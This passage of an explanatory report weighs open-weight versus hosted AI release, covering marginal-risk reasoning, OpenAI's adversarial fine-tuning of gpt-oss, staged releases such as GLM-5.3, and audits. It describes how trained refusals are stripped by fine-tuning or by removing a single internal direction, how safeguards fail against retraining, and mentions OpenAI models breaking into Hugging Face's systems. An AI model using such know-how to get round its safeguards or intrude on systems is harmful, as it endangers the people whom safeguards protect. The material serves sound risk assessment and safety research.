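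The steps do not always favour open release. Kapoor and colleagues applied them to fake sexual images of real people and found that open image models added considerable risk. People had long made such images with photo editors, but an open model can be adapted to depict a particular person, and non-experts can then run the adapted version on a phone or laptop. There were already victims, and it was too late to stop the models from spreading.

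They judged the added risk to be low for software that searches for security flaws. Attackers already had automated tools, there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models for this purpose, and defenders could use the same models with better access to their own systems. But this judgement assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. In April 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, saw two closed models make some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. By the summer, the best open-weight model it had tested was only months behind the closed ones. The 2024 judgement may still be right, but its assumption needs checking again.

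The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported a high-level consensus by January 2025 that people should judge openness by its marginal risk, meaning how much it raises or lowers risk relative to existing alternatives. People who agree on this can still reach opposite conclusions because they compare openness with different alternatives.

The invented example used a baseline success rate of 0.1%. If another open-weight model had already raised it to 0.4%, the new model would add one success a year instead of four. A hosted model with the same ability is harder to account for. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted models are safe, since people get around their safeguards too. But it would also be wrong to count everything a hosted model can do as help that attackers already have, because its developer may block most attackers and could block more next month. A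 developer that publishes weights cannot take them back if the baseline later falls.

Small increases in risk can also add up to a large one. Suppose that four developers each publish a model that raises the success rate by 0.1 percentage points over the previous one. Each release adds one success a year, which is just within the limit, but together they add four. Assessing marginal risk helps decide whether one release makes a difference, but someone also has to track the total increase across releases.

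Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their steps cover only threats somebody has thought of, and provide no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of publication or the downsides of withholding a model. The decision is easy when the marginal risk is low, but when it is moderate, the developer still has to decide how much the benefits to researchers, small companies and defenders are worth.

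### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used both methods before it published two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether hostile outsiders could train the larger model until it reached OpenAI's High level in biology and chemistry or in hacking. It also asked whether publishing that model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

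Wallace, Watkins and colleagues carried out the experiment at OpenAI and describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They played the part of an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. Using the company's most effective training methods, they made a version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused. They trained one version further on biology, with a web browser, and another on 264 challenges from hacking competitions. OpenAI did not publish any of these versions.

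For comparison, they tested three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also tested o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below the High level. In biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by evading the hosted model's safeguards. They added human experts' scores where they could.

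The biology version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the three other internal tests. It also did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, although Wallace and colleagues had added training material specifically for this. On four further tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but some of the differences were within the margin of error. Without the extra training or the browser, gpt-oss scored about the same as another open-weight model on most of the tests.

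Training for hacking made little difference. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model succeeded in simulated computer networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches too soon, which more hacking practice did not fix. An attacker can keep trying, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That might be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

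OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues thought that publishing the model might add a little new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. Their findings contributed to the decision to publish.

The comparison has errors in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models and probably overestimated what gpt-oss added. But their training data was limited and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Most of the biology tests used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps. The team did not test whether gpt-oss could automate AI research, because they considered it far from the High level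 in that area and did not expect extra training to change that.

OpenAI used the comparison with o3 as evidence of gpt-oss's ability and placed it below the High level. But OpenAI could monitor o3's users and close their accounts, so an open-weight model with the same ability would be riskier. A level that suits hosted models may therefore be too high for open ones.

METR (2025) reviewed the method at OpenAI's request. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published review. METR made 17 recommendations, each of which had to be feasible within 14 working days, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations fully implemented. The sixth was that OpenAI should give clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI answered that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose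 them. Outsiders therefore cannot check how close gpt-oss's published scores came to the thresholds for High.

METR was also not asked about attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights. Nobody in this example means any harm, but other people could end up with a model that OpenAI never tested. Retraining and republishing of this kind is difficult to include in a test before release, but it is one of the ordinary ways people use open-weight models.

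The study is much better evidence about gpt-oss than about open models in general. In August 2025, OpenAI considered all the models it had evaluated to be well below the High level for hacking. About a year later, it was treating Astra as Critical. Wallace and colleagues had anticipated such progress. They wrote that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace, and that developers would then need new ways to release them safely. They also recommended assessing a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk, so that a series of small increases would not add up to a dangerous level unnoticed.

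### Few developers test for this

OpenAI's experiment remains unusual. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly evaluate open-weight models with practices designed for closed models, and that these practices do not account for the particular risks of open weights. They propose a set of approaches for evaluating models in proportion to those risks. They also reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family had been evaluated with all four approaches they checked for, and most with none.

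These numbers measure evaluation practices, not danger. A weak model may be harmless even if nobody has tested it thoroughly, and proportionality should not require a million-dollar experiment for every small model. But the lack of testing makes it harder to know which models are harmless. It also makes marginal risk harder to assess, because a developer needs to know what attackers could already do with existing models. Wallace and colleagues had to estimate this from tests of unmodified competing models.

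Cost is part of the explanation, because a company that gives its model away may earn little from it directly, and few such companies have OpenAI's training software, biologists or computing budget. If several developers shared test results, or an outside organisation tested the leading open models in the same way, no developer would have to establish the baseline alone.

### Lower thresholds for open release

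Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models. In it, they propose that developers consider four dimensions together when deciding how much risk is too much.

| Dimension | What the developer considers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where and how people use the model, and who oversees it | Uses vary widely, and no one can enforce the same conditions on all of them |
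| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm, including attackers, operating mistakes and faults in the model | All four groups of potential attackers get access at once |
| Enabling capability | The abilities that make a harmful outcome possible | The developer has to count what a well-resourced outsider could draw out by further training |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand the harm and recover | Defenders also get the model and can adapt it |

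The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of it society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds what society can absorb. This comparison also places the model in one of three zones, which determines the kinds of release the framework allows.

From this, Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should cross a given threshold at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. In the invented example, a hosted model with safeguards that stop 95% of attempts could raise the success rate from 0.1% to 2.1% before it added one success a year. An open-weight model without safeguards would reach the same limit at 0.2%, so its permissible improvement is 20 times smaller, although the unacceptable amount of harm is the same. The difference depends on how well the hosted model's safeguards work. If they stopped only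 half of all attempts, the hosted model's permissible improvement would be twice as large as the open-weight model's.

The extra allowance for hosted models is not always justified. Tse and colleagues point out that customers who pay to train a hosted model further can sometimes override its safeguards, and that a developer may see only part of what its customers do. A company that sets a high threshold for its hosted model should be able to show that its safeguards work under attack.

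Resilience could instead raise the threshold. If companies that make DNA to order screened every request for dangerous sequences, a model's advice on obtaining them would be less useful to an attacker. Defenders can also run open weights on their own computers, adapt them to their systems and respond to threats without waiting for an outside company. Tse and colleagues think that thresholds for open models might therefore rise over time, provided that defences improve faster than the models and attackers' access to them. It is also hard to say whose defences should count, because published weights cross borders at once and a developer cannot limit its release to well-prepared countries.

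The framework gives no numbers for any of this and recommends an overall judgement. No one has reliable figures for how often attackers try or succeed, so this is understandable, but two companies could apply the framework to the same model and disagree. It also leaves out loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk more than closed release does. They intend to add it if such evidence appears.

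The framework also recommends matching the amount of testing to how the model compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them would receive the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that equals them would go through standard tests, and one well below them would need only simpler checks and community oversight. This saves effort where the marginal risk is likely to be low. But the best closed models keep improving, and once they are capable of serious attacks, an open model can be well behind them and still be dangerous. Tse and colleagues partly address this by telling developers to review how risk accumulates over successive releases, and to test again after any material change in training, tools or form of release.

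Z.AI has a commercial interest in keeping open release possible, yet it has endorsed stricter limits for open models than for hosted ones. This makes that part of the framework more persuasive than if it had come from a company that sells only hosted models.

### How much credit built-in safeguards deserve

So far the example has treated safeguards as either fully working or absent. But some safeguards are built into the weights, so every copy includes them. If they still work after tampering, the developer can count them when it estimates the risk of publication.

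Trained refusals deserve the least credit because outsiders can remove them, as the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes. They still stop accidental misuse and discourage people who would not bother to look for another version. But a developer estimating what a capable attacker could do should not count them.

Researchers have tried to make protections that are harder to remove, either by training refusals more deeply into the model or by making it forget dangerous knowledge. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) used case studies to show that testing these defences is extremely difficult, and that the tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is. Worst-case testing in general has the same weakness, because a safeguard that survives every attack its inventors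 tried may fail against one they did not think of.

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. An attacker then can't recover that knowledge from the weights and has to teach it to the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on the full collection of text and others on collections without documents related to biological threats. Because the models were otherwise the same, the researchers could attribute differences between them to the missing text.

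The researchers first flagged documents that contained enough terms from a list of suspicious ones. This caught about 8% of documents in the main training stage, and the strictest version of the filter removed everything it flagged. In another version, used for the final stage of training, a small language model read the flagged documents and put back those it judged harmless. This reduced the share removed at that stage from about 9% to 5%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

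The filtered models knew much less about the targeted subjects and did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tasks. More importantly, they withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) about biological threats. Attackers had undone earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, within a few hundred steps. In their own comparison, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the best of these safeguards.

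Yet the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of harmful material helped against this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that both trained the model further and supplied the information. A filtered model is therefore safest when the dangerous material is hard to find, because the filter mainly just adds some work for the attacker if anyone can look the material up.

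The models were also small and, by the standards of 2025, weak. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it answered half the questions correctly on a public multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%. The test covered harmless knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to make one. A much larger model might work out some of the removed knowledge from general biology, or learn it from documents the filter missed.

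OpenAI's results with gpt-oss are less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and roughly halved the data from several other biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability for which the company had not made this reduction. They trained both models not to refuse and expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but the two scored about the same. They concluded that this kind of filtering had brought no easy gains. They also saw a possible advantage in the result. If halving the data had not made the model worse, an attacker might not gain much by adding it back.

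The two findings conflict less than they seem to. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything on their subject, while OpenAI halved the amount of some broader material, and a large model may learn a fact just as well from half as many examples. OpenAI also compared two models that may have differed in other ways. *Deep Ignorance* is the better experiment on what filtering does, but gpt-oss is closer to the models that companies publish. Developers can't treat filtering as evidence of safety until someone has tested the resulting model.

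Hacking skill is probably harder to filter out than knowledge of particular pathogens. An attacker needs to read code, notice mistakes and carry out a long series of steps, and a model learns all of this from ordinary programming. The failures of gpt-oss fit this explanation, because they came mostly from general weaknesses that later models have largely overcome. A developer could remove some of this material too, but the model would then be worse at the work people want it for.

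In the invented example, filtering would lower the 0.5% success rate, while external safeguards only reduce the number of attempts that benefit from the model. If filtering prevented half of the increase, the success rate would be 0.3%, and the open-weight model would add two successes a year instead of four, which is still over the limit of one. The hosted model would add only 0.1. The developer could count the reduction from filtering only if it held up after testers had trained the model on the filtered-out material and given it a search tool.

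## Choosing between hosted, staged and open release

A developer can host a model first and publish its weights later, but it can't withdraw the weights once they're public, because the copies people have already downloaded keep working. Tse and colleagues therefore describe open-weight release as one-directional. Hosting keeps both choices available, which is valuable when the developer isn't sure how dangerous the model is. But researchers, small companies and defenders go without the weights while the developer waits.

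### From hosted access to public weights

The most cautious form of release is to host the model and admit only selected users. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by Mira Murati's AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic first offered it to a small group of trusted organisations so they could prepare their defences. A developer can also open its hosted service to anyone who signs up and watch for misuse. Either way, the developer keeps all six powers of control, from monitoring use to withdrawing the model.

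With hosted fine-tuning, customers train their own version of the model, but the weights stay on the provider's computers. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, and argues that it gives users most of the benefits of openness while the provider can still monitor them and revoke access. The company concedes that customers can get more dangerous help this way than by only sending requests to the model. Its argument depends on customers being unable to download the trained weights.

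For research that requires looking inside the model, a developer can let vetted researchers examine and alter the weights under controlled conditions. The developer keeps full control of the model as long as no copy leaves its machines. A gated download, by contrast, gives approved users a copy. In the process shown on a Hugging Face demonstration page, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, applicants log in and accept conditions, and somebody reviews each request by hand. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, expects that developers may one day offer some weights only to verified users for approved purposes.

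| Option | What users can do | Powers the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, selected users | Send requests | All six |
| Hosted, open to the public | Send requests | All six, though identity checks are usually weaker |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train a version on the provider's computers | All six, though training can weaken built-in safeguards |
| Research access on the developer's machines | Inspect and alter the weights | All six, unless a copy leaves |
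| Gated download | Run and change their own copy | Identifying and refusing applicants before the download; none over the copies |
| Public weights | Run, change and share their own copy | None over the copies |

Developers lose most of their control at the gated download stage, before the weights are officially public. LLaMA was released this way, and its weights were circulating freely within a week. A licence can forbid sharing or certain uses, but the developer has to detect breaches and act on them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence explicitly prohibited this.

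Seger and colleagues at GovAI made an early case for using these options in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They argued that publishing some future models might do more harm than good, at least at first, and looked for other ways to get the benefits. Tse and colleagues cite the paper in support of their similar view that staged release, vetted access and controlled downloads preserve many of the benefits of openness, and that developers are therefore often choosing which channel to use rather than whether to release at all.

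### What a mistake costs

A developer that can withdraw a model can limit the harm from flaws found after release. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of having a serious flaw that does 10 units of harm a month, and somebody finds the flaw after one month. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it as soon as the flaw is found, the expected harm is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units.

If the weights are public, people keep using the model for, say, 24 months. Download sites remove it when the flaw is discovered after the first month, which halves its use. The flaw causes 10 units of harm in the first month and 5 in each of the next 23, or 125 in total, so the expected harm is 0.05 × 125 = 6.25.

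In general, the expected harm is *p* × *h* × (*d* + (1 − *t*) × (*L* − *d*)), where *p* is the chance of a flaw, *h* the monthly harm, *d* the months until discovery, *L* the months in use and *t* the share of use that the takedown ends. For a hosted model that the developer withdraws completely, *t* is 1.

| Assumption changed | Hosted | Open |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 6.25 |
| The chance of a flaw is 10% | 1 | 12.5 |
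| Discovery takes six months | 3 | 7.5 |
| The takedown has no effect | 0.5 | 12 |
| The takedown ends 90% of use | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| People use the model for only 12 months | 0.5 | 3.25 |
| An equally capable open model would have appeared after six months | 0.5 | 1.75 |

Doubling the chance of a flaw doubles both results, so it makes testing more important but leaves hosting 12.5 times safer. Slow discovery of the flaw removes much of that advantage. If nobody found it in 24 months, the hosted model would do as much harm as the open one, 12 units. A developer that hosts its model but doesn't monitor how people use it gains little safety from restricting access.

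The last row of the table matters most in practice, because developers of open models often argue that somebody else would soon publish something similar. If so, the release adds only the harm of the first six months, which is 0.05 × (10 + 5 × 5) = 1.75. This assumes that the other model would be just as harmful, which is plausible if the "flaw" is a skill that any model of similar ability would have, such as writing attack programs. It is much less plausible if the flaw is peculiar to one model, such as a hidden weakness that lets outsiders take over the programs built on it. In that case the figure goes back to 6.25.

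The argument that an equivalent model would have appeared anyway applies to the benefits of open release as well as the harms. Over 24 months, opening the model instead of hosting it adds 5.75 units of expected harm, so public weights would need to provide about 0.24 units of benefit a month to break even. If an equivalent model would appear after six months, opening adds only 1.25 units of harm, but the public also gains only six months of access, so the release would still need to provide about 0.21 units a month. The prospect of an equivalent model therefore makes the release less important but hardly changes whether it is a good idea.

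Staging helps a great deal if the flaw shows up early. Hosting the model for the first month, and publishing the weights only if nobody has found a flaw, would keep the expected harm at 0.5 but delay publication by a month. However, hosted use might not reveal a danger that appears only after someone removes the safeguards. If the hosted month revealed only half of such flaws, and the rest were found a month after publication, the expected harm would be about 3.6.

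### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI bases the choice of release on three zones of risk. A model is in the green zone if the residual risk is broadly acceptable both for the model itself and for versions others might make from it, including ones trained to do harm. The developer may then publish the weights, with documentation and a way for people to report problems.

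In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the platforms that host the model take extra measures. The developer can release the model in stages, give access to vetted researchers and auditors, allow only specific uses, or host the model while deciding whether to release the weights. A model enters the red zone when it crosses a "red line", an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable in an area such as hacking or biological weapons. The developer then suspends or postpones the release until it has reassessed the model.

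Openness makes the most difference in the yellow zone. In that zone, a companion framework for frontier models in general relies on identity checks, restrictions on requests and answers, and oversight of where people use the model, none of which applies to a downloaded copy. Tse and colleagues also warn that estimates of residual risk are less certain for open-weight models because nobody knows how long the built-in safeguards will last.

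The framework is less clear about how a staged release should end. Staging is a yellow-zone measure, but if the last stage is publishing the weights, it removes the restrictions that made the risk tolerable. This implies that a model must qualify for the green zone before that stage, though the framework doesn't say so explicitly. It does cover models that turn out to belong in the red zone after their weights are published. The developer can reclassify such a model but can't withdraw the weights, so other organisations have to limit the damage.

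### GLM-5.3, a release with a two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before, as quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

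Z.AI had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew faster than the company expected. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that scores rose from 77.2% for GLM-5.2 to 84.5% for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws, and from 24.4% to 54.4% on ExploitBench, the browser-attack benchmark that OpenAI used for Astra. Two hosted American models scored 78.0% and 76.5% on ExploitBench, so GLM-5.3 was still well behind them at building attacks, though level with them at finding flaws.

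Vetted security partners examined the model first, in controlled settings, and broader hosted access followed. Z.AI reserved the most sensitive attack functions for these partners and added safeguards meant to block malicious requests but allow defensive tests. It also published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and offered to scan other projects' code. The weights then came out on schedule or slightly early. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports an announcement on the evening of 28 August, while noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the files to 25 August.

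The stages gave defenders a head start that an immediate download would not have. But two weeks is a short time to fix thousands of flaws, and a fix doesn't protect users who don't install the update. It is also hard to tell whether the evaluation could have changed the decision. Z.AI announced the length of the delay in advance, and the model card contains benchmark scores but no results from the safety evaluation. A stage works as a check only if some result would stop the developer from moving on, and outsiders don't know what that result would have been here. Tse and colleagues use the release as an example of good practice, but they don't place GLM-5.3 in a zone. Three of them are listed as contributors from Z.AI, so the company is partly judging its own release.

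The GLM-5.3 licence allows people to run, change and sell the model. Organisations must pass a security review only if they have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model as a service to others. This requirement would cover some of the largest cloud companies, which probably have strong security teams already, but not a small hosting provider that runs the model without filters.

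Any delay would also have had a limited effect. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June, and all the improvement came from further training. A group with enough money and expertise could have started from the older weights and tried to train in the same skills. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore account for the capabilities others might later add to them. GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 shows how much further training can add.

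Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the weights once they were released. Hugging Face's page for the model has since recorded about 410,000 downloads in a month and lists 37 compressed versions, which need less memory to run. The download count does not show how many people use the model, and a model with 753 billion parameters is still too large for most people's computers.

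### How Thinking Machines and Meta decide

Thinking Machines also proposes widening access in stages, each with its own purpose. Defenders get early access to find and fix weaknesses, and may then train the model for their own work. Safety researchers study its internal workings, and the public uses it under monitoring so that the company can see what misuse to expect once the controls are removed. At every step the company wants to choose "the most open option the evidence supports". A model may stay at one stage permanently, or move on later because defences have improved.

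Thinking Machines put the weights of its Inkling model online at launch in July, but held back those of Inkling-Small until it had finished testing (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). For both releases, it relied mostly on marginal risk, meaning the risk each model added beyond that of existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. The company also trained versions that complied with harmful requests, and found that they were no more useful for weapons or hacking than open models already available to download.

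This test was more limited than OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss, which also included training the model on biology and hacking. The difference matters less for Inkling because it was not among the most capable models. Thinking Machines acknowledges that its approach will have to change for stronger models, but does not specify what evidence should allow a move to the next stage or what should stop it. Without those criteria, the company's managers can interpret "the most open option the evidence supports" however they want.

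Meta presented the current version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The framework rates a model's risk as "critical", "high", or "moderate or lower". Meta may release a model rated high only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. The rating depends on how the model is released, so the same model can be acceptable as a hosted service but not as a download.

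For hacking, for example, Meta gives the model ten attempts at each of a set of simple challenges. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high for that form of release and holds it back until harder tests are complete. Testers give the model tools when assessing it for a hosted service, and for open weights they also train it further to find the most it can do. When they test an open model's safeguards, they have to assume that attackers can retrain it. Retraining can remove trained refusals, so this rule should make it very hard for Meta to publish any model that is dangerous without those refusals.

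The two companies also measure risk against different baselines. Thinking Machines compares a model with other open-weight models, so the baseline rises with each release. Meta asks whether the model enables a catastrophe that people could not cause with existing tools and without general-purpose AI, so a rival's release does not loosen Meta's limit.

Meta has also promised to update its published risk report when it opens a model that was previously closed. This responds to a criticism from Özcan and colleagues, who faulted the company in 2025 for publishing its most advanced models without any public assessment under its own framework, which did not require one at the time. The promise will soon apply, if it hasn't already. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Meta published the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer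 and said it planned to do the same for Muse Spark 1.2, the most advanced model it offered.

### The case for open release

Researchers have learned things from open weights that they could hardly have learned through a hosted service. Among the examples Thinking Machines gives is the finding that refusal in language models depends on a single direction in the model's internal activity, so that removing it makes the model comply. Refusal also depends heavily on the first few words or parts of words of an answer. These findings expose weaknesses in safeguards that developers of hosted models need to know about too. Open weights also let other scientists repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, when a company might have withdrawn a hosted version.

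When weights are public, outsiders can check a developer's claims without its permission. They can look for biases and flaws, and attack the model with the same methods a real attacker would use. Vetted access allows some of this testing, but the developer chooses who gets it. Most developers who release weights still keep their training data and code private, so outsiders cannot check everything.

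People can run an open-weight model on their own machines, which lets them keep confidential data there and work without a reliable internet connection. They can also adapt the model to a language or profession that a large company has no reason to serve, and keep using a version that works for them even if the developer changes or ends its own service.

Competition is another benefit, because a small company can build on a published model without paying to develop one. But Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models and had to infer them from open science and open-source software. Openness probably creates economic value, but nobody has a good estimate of it that a developer could weigh against the risk of a particular release.

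There is better evidence that open weights help defenders, at least in one case. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards on American frontier models had blocked its requests. Since it had its own copy of GLM-5.2, it did not have to persuade anyone that it was the victim. A program that vets defenders might have given it a hosted model without such refusals, but it would have had to enrol before the emergency.

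Lastly, open release can spread power. Fortune (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in an August 2026 essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. If everyone depends on a few hosts, those hosts can decide who may use the best models, at what price and for what. The argument suits Meta, which competes with these companies, but it can still be right. A more serious problem is that open release also depends on a few companies, which can stop publishing at any time. Meta had moved away from open weights before it returned to them. The largest models also need expensive computers, so publishing them gives power mainly to other companies and governments, and less to individuals.

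Some of these benefits do not require public weights. Vetted access can support much of the research and defence work, and a licensed copy on a customer's own machines can protect private data. But competition and less concentrated power depend on people having a model that the developer cannot take away, so a release that lets the developer withdraw the model provides less of both benefits.

### The case for holding back the most capable weights

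Holding a model back can be justified even if most users are not dangerous, because a published model also reaches the few people who want to cause severe harm and have the skill to use it. Publishing too late loses some months of benefits, but a developer cannot correct the mistake of publishing too early, so it has good reason to wait when the possible harm is severe and poorly understood.

It applies only to the few models that might be capable of such harm. Most open-weight models are much weaker than frontier models, and holding them back would give up a great deal for very little safety. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They also point out that under voluntary rules, one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

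In August 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells access to hosted models, so it benefits when people distrust open ones. In the same month, the security company Dream reported that open-source AI agents had been used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But a case like this does not show how much more the attackers could do with the agents than without them.

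By contrast, a test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, suggested that open models were still far less dangerous than the best hosted ones. The British and American institutes that evaluate AI models examined it in July, shortly before its developer was due to publish the weights, for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, in the 41 tasks on ExploitBench. The most capable hosted models, tested without safeguards, did so in 20 tasks on average. However, in Z.AI's own tests a few weeks later, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on that benchmark and Kimi K3 only 32.2%, so open models may not have stayed that far behind for long.

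GLM-5.2's built-in safeguards offered little additional protection. CAISI, the American institute, found that the model would help an agent develop attacks even with the safeguards in place, so an attacker might not need to remove them.

### What the replies leave standing

Supporters of open release can answer that withholding the weights achieves little if another developer soon publishes a similar model. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the open-weight model most capable at hacking trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. The six months in the invented example are therefore realistic for a company at the frontier. The delay would still be useful if defenders used it to fix their systems with the hosted model. Otherwise it would mostly postpone both the harm and the benefits.

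But whether another model appears depends partly on what the other developers expect. Suppose four developers could each publish an equally capable model, six months apart. Each can truthfully say that holding back alone would delay the harm by only six months. If all four held back, they would prevent the 6.25 units of expected harm. So even a correct prediction that others will publish can be a poor reason for the group to go ahead. However, a developer that holds back alone gives up the benefits and prevents only part of the harm, so those who want restraint usually want it to be collective.

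The same problem arises when small added risks accumulate over successive releases. A developer can see the growth by using a fixed baseline like Meta's, but it still has to decide what to do when the total risk is already too high and its own release would add only a little. Refusing to publish would then have little effect on the total, but publishing would permanently increase it.

Supporters of openness can reply that defences also accumulate. Once somebody has fixed a flaw in Linux, later models cannot use it against an updated machine. This is a good argument for giving defenders capable models early, but a weaker one for publishing the weights at the same time, because attackers can use a flaw until every affected organisation has installed the fix. The argument is weaker still for biological weapons, since nobody can distribute a vaccine as quickly as a software update. A waiting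 period that is long enough for one danger may therefore be much too short for another. A developer cannot publish the weights with only some of the model's abilities switched on, so it has to wait for the slowest defence that matters.

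## Auditing the model and its developer

In most of the assessments described so far, the developer chose the tests and decided what to publish. In an audit, someone independent of the developer checks the model or the developer against a stated standard, such as a law, an industry norm or the developer's own safety policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes in detail that auditors get secure access to frontier developers' non-public information, verify their claims about safety and security, and compare their systems and practices with the relevant standards. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI products, which would benefit if audits became common.

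Testing measures what a model does, and red-teaming simulates an attack on the model or its safeguards. Both can supply evidence for an audit, but neither requires an outsider or a standard. For example, the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra with its hacking challenges, and an auditor could have used the results to judge whether OpenAI followed its own framework in releasing Astra. Internal reviews are conducted by the company's own staff, so people who distrust the company have little reason to trust them.

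### What auditors examine

An auditor can examine the model, its safeguards or the developer's organisation. An audit of the model may check whether the developer's tests could have revealed a dangerous ability. An audit of the safeguards checks whether filters, account checks, monitoring and the security of the weights work in the live service. An audit of the organisation establishes who can approve or stop a release, and whether staff follow the written procedure when a launch is close.

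An audit of a single model or safeguard can be correct and still give a false picture of the company. A developer may have a well-protected public model and a more capable internal one with fewer restrictions. It may loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool after the auditor has left. It may also secure its public service but protect its weights poorly, so that a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor approved. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, because a gap in the records of how that hardware was used could point to a training run the auditors don't know about.

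### From scope to follow-up

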